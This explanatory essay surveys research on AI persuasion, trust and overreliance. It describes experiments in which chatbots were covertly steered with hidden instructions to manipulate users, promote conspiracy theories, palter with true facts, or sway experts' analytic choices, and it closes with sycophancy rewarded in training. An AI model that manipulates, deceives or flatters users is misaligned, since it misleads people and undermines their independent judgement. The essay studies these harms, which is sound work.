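About a third of the participants read a set of cards. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, under one of two sets of instructions. With *explicit steering*, the team gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. With *non-explicit steering*, the team gave it the same kind of hidden goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison shows what a conversation adds to slanted reading. This is a stricter test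 than in the other experiments, which used neutral chats for comparison.

In the policy task, the model argued for or against a national proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments. Participants could then offer to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (up to $3 in the United States) to a campaign group. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a $1 bonus on their choice. The health task offered two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects, and participants could ask to see a health adviser or trade some of their bonus for a trial pack. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the team told participants this afterwards.

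The team compared each group's odds of changing a belief or agreeing to act with the card readers' odds. The table shows where the team found statistically reliable differences across the three countries.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing belief grew stronger | Both AI versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and explicit steering did best | Non-explicit steering did worse than the cards |
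| Belief reversed | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Explicit steering beat the cards and the other version |
| Agreed to sign or seek advice | Both beat the cards | No difference | No difference |
| Gave up or staked money | No difference | Both beat the cards | No difference |

The weak results in health may have several causes. Gemini's safety training might have made it cautious, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the team presented them as reviews from other users. Results in India also differed reliably from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer that tests only in Western countries could easily misjudge a model's effects elsewhere.

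To measure propensity, or how often the model manipulates, the team had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and invented urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. A model may therefore use manipulative tactics even when it has only a goal to promote.

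Even so, the policy conversations with more than three times as many manipulative replies were no more effective. Disparaging another group or casting doubt on the person's surroundings was associated with more change in belief, while appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less. No tactic was reliably linked to what people did.

Akbulut and colleagues don't settle on an explanation, but a few are plausible. People may resist guilt and fear because these tactics are easy to notice. Both versions of the model also offered ordinary arguments, and if information accounts for most of the persuasion, as the British experiments suggest, extra pressure may add little. The model might also use fear in response to disagreement, rather than causing it. The outcome measures can't separate honest from manipulative influence, so the team calls what it measured "persuasive efficacy".

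A model that uses few manipulative tactics may still have substantial influence. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) writes that Google uses these experiments to test its models. The company has also added an exploratory threshold to its safety rules for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm. King cautions that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

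### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If people respond to good evidence, a chatbot should persuade them more easily of true claims than of false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for or against it. The figures below are changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

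| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The researchers' instructions allowed the models to lie in every row except the third. Arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage on average, and OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-4o made little difference. Large shifts toward the truth were more common, however. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved 7% that far. In the last experiment, participants drafted social media posts, and arguments against a theory changed what they were willing to share far more than arguments for it did.

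The instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the promotion effect by about two thirds and left debunking almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o stopped supporting the theory and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had only 64% of the standard model's effect. Even without this instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. All these models now have successors, so the ranking is out of date, but the result shows that developers can build this kind of resistance into a capable model.

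Corrections worked well too. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But few people who pick up a false belief from a chatbot will get a rebuttal minutes later that addresses exactly what the chatbot told them.

### Can true facts manipulate?

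Someone could accept all these results but deny that most of them show harm. A chatbot that changes a person's mind with facts treats her as someone who can reason, and medical ethicists have traditionally regarded rational persuasion as always permissible. Presenting large amounts of evidence can debunk a conspiracy theory as well as promote one. Every answer leaves something out, and human campaigners are selective too. Hackenburg and colleagues argue in their study of expert persuaders that AI should be judged by whether it does better or worse than the advocacy it displaces.

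These are good reasons not to treat persuasiveness itself as a fault, but a chatbot can still mislead people with accurate claims. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as it did across all of those conversations. About nine in ten of the theories in the study were false, so people were reaching false conclusions from mostly true statements. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A model can do it by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them.

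A chatbot has to choose which facts to mention, but that doesn't excuse choosing them to leave a false impression. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle answers a similar defence of nudging with the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a crowded train. The man can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival candidate out of the doors just as they close.

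Selective argument is more dangerous in a chatbot conversation than in a courtroom or an election debate, where an opponent can supply what the other side omits. A chatbot user usually hears one side, in private, and can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes. El-Sayed and colleagues treat arguments in terms that the listener can't understand as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. Presenting claims too fast for anyone to weigh arguably belongs in the same category, though they don't make that claim.

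A reasonable test is whether the person would still be persuaded after learning the most important facts that the chatbot left out. Suppose the bank's chatbot gives the customer ten accurate facts about how much mortgage payments have risen in the past but never mentions the £6,000 fee for leaving early. If she would have turned the mortgage down on learning of the fee, the chatbot misled her, even though a fact-checker would find no false claims in the conversation. A later section looks at assistants that steer purchases in this way.

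## Why large effects in persuasion experiments may shrink in ordinary use

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this "enforced exposure". Such experiments measure how much a political conversation changes people's views, but not how often people have one. Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday may never mention politics, and a chatbot that brings it up anyway is easy to notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the *New York Times* reported it.

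### An eight-week field experiment

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that could try to persuade users only when a conversation gave it an opportunity. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After a four-week settling-in period, 3,160 people entered the experiment. The team preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any results.

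The topic was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. The team chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and automation. They assigned people at random to three groups:

- **Stealth (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the person's existing view of basic income. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally.
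- **Overt (632 people).** These participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.
- **Control (1,106 people).** These participants used the ordinary chatbot and then chatted about autumn during the final survey.

The table shows how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued for. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

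| Measure | Stealth, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income, three questions (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The overt effect is clear. A tiny stealth effect seems more likely than none, but the evidence for it is thin. On the three-question measure, chance would produce a shift this large in the expected direction about one time in 40. The one-point shift in support could easily be chance, though that measure is cruder because someone who moves from strong opposition to neutrality still counts as a vote against. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no reliable effect in any week and no upward trend.

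### Why the stealth effect was so small

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, even though the team paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The team then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised that share to 60% by the end. The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to bring up most other political subjects. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

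Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap, however. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on those who actually received an argument:

**0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations**

This stealth effect is still only about a fifth of the overt effect. One likely reason is that a passing mention is weaker than a full argument. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, against 212 in an overt one. Timing also matters, because the overt group answered the questions straight after the conversation, whereas someone in the stealth group might have seen the last argument weeks earlier. The stealth effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an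 opening in the day before the survey, and 0.06 for openings in the previous week. This pattern is consistent with the effect fading, although these people chose their own topics and so may differ from everyone else.

Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, so we don't know how long either effect lasted. An earlier test on the same service gives some indication. Researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health. Compared with a balanced chatbot, it moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

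### From one person to ten million

A small average effect can still add up to a lot of people. The total depends on several factors:

**people moved = users × share reached × share who engage × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts**

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users. In one case, 1% of them have an overtly persuasive conversation. In the other, the company adds a stealth instruction that applies to all users. The one-point stealth effect is already an average over the whole group, including the 40% who never saw a mention, so it doesn't need to be reduced further to account for reach.

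| Method | Users affected | Shift | People moved | Range from the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 100,000 | 21 points | 21,000 | 17,000 to 25,000 |
| Stealth | 10 million | 1 point | 100,000 | −160,000 to 370,000 |

On the central estimates, stealth persuasion sways almost five times as many people as overt persuasion. Overt persuasion would match that number if about 4.8% of users had a persuasive conversation.

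This undercuts Velez and colleagues' conclusion that an AI company needs overt persuasion to have a meaningful effect. That is true for each person, but a company that controls a popular chatbot can reach all its users, so the total effect may be large even if no individual moves much. The conclusion stands if the small effect is actually zero, but if it is even half a point, stealth persuasion across 10 million users would move 50,000 people, more than twice the overt total.

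Neither total is a forecast of votes, because the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed and the totals include movement in both directions. A company promoting basic income could win over only those who didn't already support it, about 40% of the participants. The overt figure also reflects opinions minutes after a conversation. In the contest between AI and expert human persuaders, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. At that rate, the 21,000 would shrink to about 3,000.

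The assumption that 1% of users have an overt conversation is a guess, but a plausible one. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in one recent week about 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. These are shares of conversations, not users, and a regular user has many conversations. If 125 people each had 80 conversations, the minimum that Velez and colleagues paid for during the eight weeks, a rate of 0.01% would produce one such request among them. A biased chatbot would have an obvious opportunity to persuade anyone who asked.

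A company that wanted a bigger effect could make its chatbot push harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version raised people's ratings of whether the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The overt conversation's effect on whether people felt the chatbot was trying to persuade them was about twelve times as large. People who talked to the restrained version were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the control group, but the team was paying them to chat, so the experiment can't show whether they would have left.

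Outside auditors could also catch a company by repeatedly asking its chatbot the same questions and watching for a political shift in the answers. An instruction tailored to each user's opinions, like the one in this experiment, would be harder to detect this way, because an auditor's new account contains no opinions for the chatbot to argue against.

### The case that real-world persuasion is missing

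If AI can out-argue world-champion debaters, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in elections and on social media and found very little. US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans paid for about 90% of these, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if AI messages had produced a late swing.

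The polling argument is weak. Polls are wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error in favour of one party could hide a small effect in favour of the other. An AI-generated advertisement is also a fixed message, whereas the experiments with the largest effects used conversations in which the AI answered each person's objections.

Tadepalli's evidence from propaganda is better. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, published in 2024, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The operations could produce as much text as they wanted, but they had no audience. OpenAI can report only on the operations it catches, but it is hard to see why those would be the least popular ones.

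Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly explains the gap by arguing that being persuasive is the easy part, while getting people's attention is difficult and changing an opinion they already hold is even harder. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. That is a useful saving for a campaign, but AI persuasion is still far from free.

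AI can clearly persuade people outside a laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of real users. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Nobody paid the people they persuaded, but these people had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention first.

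### What campaigns did with AI texting

Campaigns can't add hidden instructions to ChatGPT, so they have to contact voters themselves. In 2026 some did this by text message. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and an AI system takes over if the voter replies. The system draws on material the campaign has approved, and it can record what each voter cares about for use in later messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, adopted such a system despite being "personally pretty against AI". He wanted voters to feel that the campaign was listening to them.

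The published results are mostly reply counts. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Marty Santalucia, a partner at the AI texting firm Vector Political, said that about 5–10% of people reply and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That means between one in 200 and one in 50 recipients have anything like a sustained conversation. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Those figures come from a company that sells the service. Tadepalli cites a campaign where only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied.

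Defend Our Courts, a group campaigning in a Wisconsin judicial race, told Wisconsin Public Radio that its AI assistant had texted more than 1.1 million voters listed as undecided. Just over 10,000 (0.9%) replied. If every one of them had a full conversation and moved as much as the overt group in the basic-income experiment, the campaign would have gained about 2,100 supporters, and fewer by polling day if the effect faded. Its candidate won, but that doesn't show how many votes the texts brought in.

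To measure the effect of its texts, a campaign would have to leave a random set of voters off its list and compare them with the rest. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) covers research on ordinary texts. Reply counts don't show whether AI texts raise turnout any more than ordinary ones do. Vendors told NPR that their clients prefer not to talk about using AI, partly because they don't know how the public will react. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell voters in the first message if they are dealing with a virtual assistant.

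### Why the effects could still grow

Small effects matter most in close elections. If one voter in a hundred switches sides, one candidate loses a point and the other gains one, so the gap between them changes by two points. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close race, but they would expect a smaller one in a prominent election, where people hold firmer views than they do on basic income.

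There is less support for the idea that small effects build up through repetition. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Eight weeks of occasional mentions can't rule out a build-up over several years, but the weekly surveys showed no sign of one starting.

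A chatbot's effect on people doesn't need to last to change their votes if it reaches them just before they vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share found in the autumn. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood. But people asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote. Many voters know little about these contests, so one answer could have a large influence on their choice.

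Campaigns may also be using AI badly so far. Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* argues that no candidate has yet done with AI what Barack Obama's campaign did with social media. Convos, an AI texting company, told NPR that it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 by July 2026. The practice is growing from a small base, but sending more texts won't help much if 99 in 100 voters ignore them.

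A more promising route for campaigns is to influence what ordinary chatbots tell people who ask. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that found chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republicans' economic case than of the Democrats'. The study suggests that chatbots reproduce a party's argument better when its campaign material, official records and press coverage all frame an issue the same way. A party that achieved this consistency could reach voters who had started the conversation themselves, without needing access to the chatbot's instructions.

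## How people come to trust wrong answers

A chatbot can leave someone with a false belief without trying to persuade them of anything. Most people who ask a question want an answer they can use, and they have to decide whether to accept the one they get. There are four possible cases:

| | The person accepts the answer | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
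| The system is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong and the user could have done better without it. The second condition excludes users who would have made the same mistake alone, because accepting the output left them no worse off. Underreliance means rejecting correct output. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output.

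### How a helpful tool becomes a harmful one

Suppose a payroll clerk works out holiday pay correctly 80% of the time on her own, and her employer gives her a chatbot. She accepts its advice 95% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. When she rejects the advice, she relies on her own judgement, which is still right 80% of the time.

At first the chatbot is right in 90% of cases. Then the company buys a business whose staff work irregular hours. The chatbot is right in only 60% of cases there, but the clerk's habits stay the same.

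| Out of 1,000 cases | Chatbot right 90% of the time | Chatbot right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts right advice | 855 correct | 570 correct |
| She rejects right advice | 36 of 45 correct | 24 of 30 correct |
| She accepts wrong advice | 0 of 70 correct | 0 of 280 correct |
| She rejects wrong advice | 24 of 30 correct | 96 of 120 correct |
| **Total correct** | **915 (91.5%)** | **690 (69%)** |

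In the first setting the chatbot raises her accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. In the second it lowers her accuracy by 11 points, although neither she nor the software has changed. If *p* is the chatbot's accuracy, hers is:

**0.99*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*)**

This equals 80% when *p* is about 75%, so with these habits any chatbot that is less than about 75% accurate makes her worse at her job. Moving a tool to a new setting can therefore cause harm that it didn't cause in the old one.

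*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model for predicting sepsis that hospitals were already using. Routine use had not exposed the model's poor performance, but when independent researchers tested it, its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so a coin flip would score 0.5.

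### Why wrong answers are convincing

The clerk accepts 70% of the chatbot's wrong answers, but she isn't necessarily careless. One reason she accepts them is that they are fluently worded. A colleague who doesn't know the holiday-pay rules will usually hesitate, and people learn to treat hesitation as a warning, but a language model's fluent mistakes come without it.

Wrong answers from AI models often sound confident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) suggests two explanations. Human raters tend to prefer long, detailed answers, so training on their ratings may produce answers that are more convincing than they should be. Alternatively, once a model has given an answer, the most likely text to follow is a justification of it. Neither explanation has been confirmed, and both could be true.

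A good record on easy questions adds to people's trust in a chatbot. If it has handled thirty ordinary cases correctly, the clerk will probably trust it on the thirty-first, which concerns someone who changed their hours twice in a year. She may not be able to tell from its tone that this case is harder. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested current models and found that they were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

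Checking also takes time. Suppose the clerk needs 20 minutes to check an answer against the official guidance, and one answer in 50 is wrong. If she checks every answer, she spends nearly 17 hours for each mistake she finds. Skipping the check may be reasonable from her point of view, but when an answer is wrong, the employee loses the holiday pay.

Over time, people can get into the habit of accepting an AI system's answers. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* lists it among the ways that doctors' skills may decline. It can also lead people to overlook what the system missed. Sánchez reports that doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion, and also when it missed a cancer. A human-like name or voice can increase trust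 further, as a later section explains.

### What models know and what readers infer

A model often has some information about whether its answer is right, but its wording doesn't convey it. In experiments with 301 Americans, Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of this information is lost. They gave a model a question, recorded the probability it assigned to its own answer, and then had it write an explanation. Participants read the explanation without seeing the probability and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

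The team looked at the calibration and discrimination of these estimates. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When it is good, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, which the team measured with the AUC.

| Model | Discrimination by the model's own confidence | Discrimination by people reading its explanations |
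|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance. Their calibration was also worse than the models', mostly because they overestimated how accurate the answers were.

Longer explanations made people trust the answers more but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Readers who saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure" could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as those who read the long explanations.

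Part of the overestimation probably comes from the choice of questions. The team deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of the multiple-choice questions right. Participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would have trusted them too much on these questions, even if that expectation was sensible elsewhere. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are old, and the questions had short answers or a few fixed options, so the exact figures may not apply to long conversations with current models.

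The participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. The cases a chatbot gets wrong are often hard for people too, whereas the payroll example assumes that the clerk judges those cases as well as any others.

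### When experts adopt an AI agent's preferences

Companies often count on experts to resist wrong answers in their own field. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic's researchers tested this assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that works out what causes what.

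*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes the experiment, in which each specialist used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists then recommended either extending the programme to all farms or ending it. The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and another was whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

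For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The specialists didn't know about the coin flips.

The specialists chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if its preference had made no difference. Put another way, an agent's support for an option raised the share of specialists choosing it by 72 percentage points. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. When asked about the final recommendation, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's.

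Timing helps to explain this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent gave its view before the specialist took a position. In 39%, the specialist neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. But the four earlier preferences may have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an analysis the team hadn't planned, the agent's assigned preferences correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

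Both options were defensible and the specialists accepted nothing false, so none of this is overreliance in the strict sense. They were new to farming, so it may even have been sensible to listen to the AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI.

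The reports could mislead the people who read them. A board that receives the same recommendation from five analysts will take it as five independent judgements, but if all five used the same agent, the board may have little more than one. Assigning the agent's preferences by coin flip spread them evenly, whereas an ordinary agent is more consistent. KIberblick reports that without an assigned preference, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

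The study used only one task with artificial data, and the researchers told the agent to argue for one side, which ordinary users rarely do. Nearly a third of the participants had two years' experience or less in data analysis. The team also registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. Still, an effect of 72 points is too large for these limitations to explain entirely.

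Expertise may help more when there is a mistake to find. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals complete a data-science hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they finished less. The Anthropic study, by contrast, involved a choice between two reasonable measures, so there was no error for an expert to find, and neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

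### Ignoring good advice

Telling everyone to trust AI less would also cause harm. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists who used AI to help read breast scans found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. Their reading workload fell by 44%.

The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool was more accurate than two-thirds of the participating radiologists, but giving them its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. They often overrode the tool even when its confidence was high, because they didn't know when to trust it over their own judgment.

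In a randomised trial of written cases, also reviewed by Sánchez, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The obvious explanation is that the doctors relied on it too little, though they may also have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did. This was one trial of a model now several generations old, but it shows that giving people an accurate system doesn't automatically make their own answers accurate.

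### Whether people lose their own skills

The clerk's fallback accuracy of 80% might fall if she stops working out holiday pay herself. If it dropped to 70%, her accuracy with the better chatbot would fall only from 91.5% to about 91%, so her employer probably wouldn't notice until the chatbot was unavailable.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Some AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that after experienced doctors in Poland began using such a system routinely, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

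This study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have changed between them. According to *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, however, the differences in patients and procedures should have raised the detection rate. Doctors who are used to a system searching on their behalf might search less actively themselves. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the system was on.

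A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
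|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically reliable. Their rate afterwards was no different from their rate in the first phase, once the team adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the doctors in Poland were still using AI in some of their other examinations, while those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be more reassuring for a doctor who gives up the tool than for a hospital that uses it most days and occasionally has to manage without it.

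The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real decline. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish decline. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and they may have been improving with practice anyway.

### What reduces overreliance

Stating uncertainty has the clearest measured effect. Steyvers and colleagues had models write versions of their explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. The team then estimated what would happen if readers saw only the version that matched the model's actual confidence. Readers' trust would better match how often the answers were right (calibration), and readers would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones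 (discrimination).

However, their answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if you have a better source, and these participants mostly didn't know the subject. The payroll clerk could look up the guidance. The method also needs a model whose confidence is reliable enough to report. Moore's results cast doubt on that for hard questions, where a warning would be most useful.

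Another option is to require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an answer, can reduce overreliance. The Anthropic study suggests that forming an opinion first gives only partial protection. When the agent's answer conflicted with a position specialists had already taken, they switched to the agent's answer 60% of the time. However, those specialists had chosen when to take a position, so a formal requirement might work differently. It would also slow down every case, including the many in which the AI is right.

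There is less evidence about the effect of linking to sources. A link to the official guidance could cut the clerk's check from 20 minutes to two, but only if she opens it and the page supports the answer. An unopened link might just make the answer look more reliable, as extra length does. Steyvers and colleagues report mixed results from research on a related idea, highlighting the part of an image or document that supports an AI's suggestion.

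Requarth (2026) writes in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that telling people an AI is biased doesn't make them any better at avoiding its effects. Training is a common recommendation in medicine, but in one trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a model still misled doctors who had been taught about AI. Untrained doctors might have done worse, so the trial doesn't show that training is useless.

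Some checks don't depend on the user's attention. For example, ordering software could refuse any prescription for daily methotrexate for arthritis, whether a doctor or a model wrote it. Rules like this catch only mistakes that someone has foreseen, so a person still has to check for the rest.

The payroll example suggests when a checking step is worth the time. Suppose the step cuts the clerk's acceptance of wrong advice from 70% to 30%, but also lowers her acceptance of good advice to 80%. With the chatbot that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy rises from 91.5% to 92%, which may not justify the delay. With the chatbot that is right 60% of the time, her accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. That only matches her accuracy without a chatbot, so her employer would do better to take it away.

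## How agreeable answers reinforce mistaken beliefs

People often ask a chatbot a question when they already lean towards an answer. Someone who walked out of a family dinner may ask whether she was right to leave, and a sycophantic model will tell her that she was. If she was wrong, she now holds her mistaken belief more confidently. Unlike in the payroll example, the mistake starts with the user rather than the chatbot.

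### How training comes to reward agreement

Because people can't rate every answer a model produces during training, a developer usually trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would rate highly, and uses its predictions as a reward. If the raters liked answers that agreed with them, the preference model gives agreement a high score, and training on those scores makes the chatbot more agreeable. Users who enjoy this may come back more often and give its answers a thumbs-up, and the developer may use those ratings in the next round of training.

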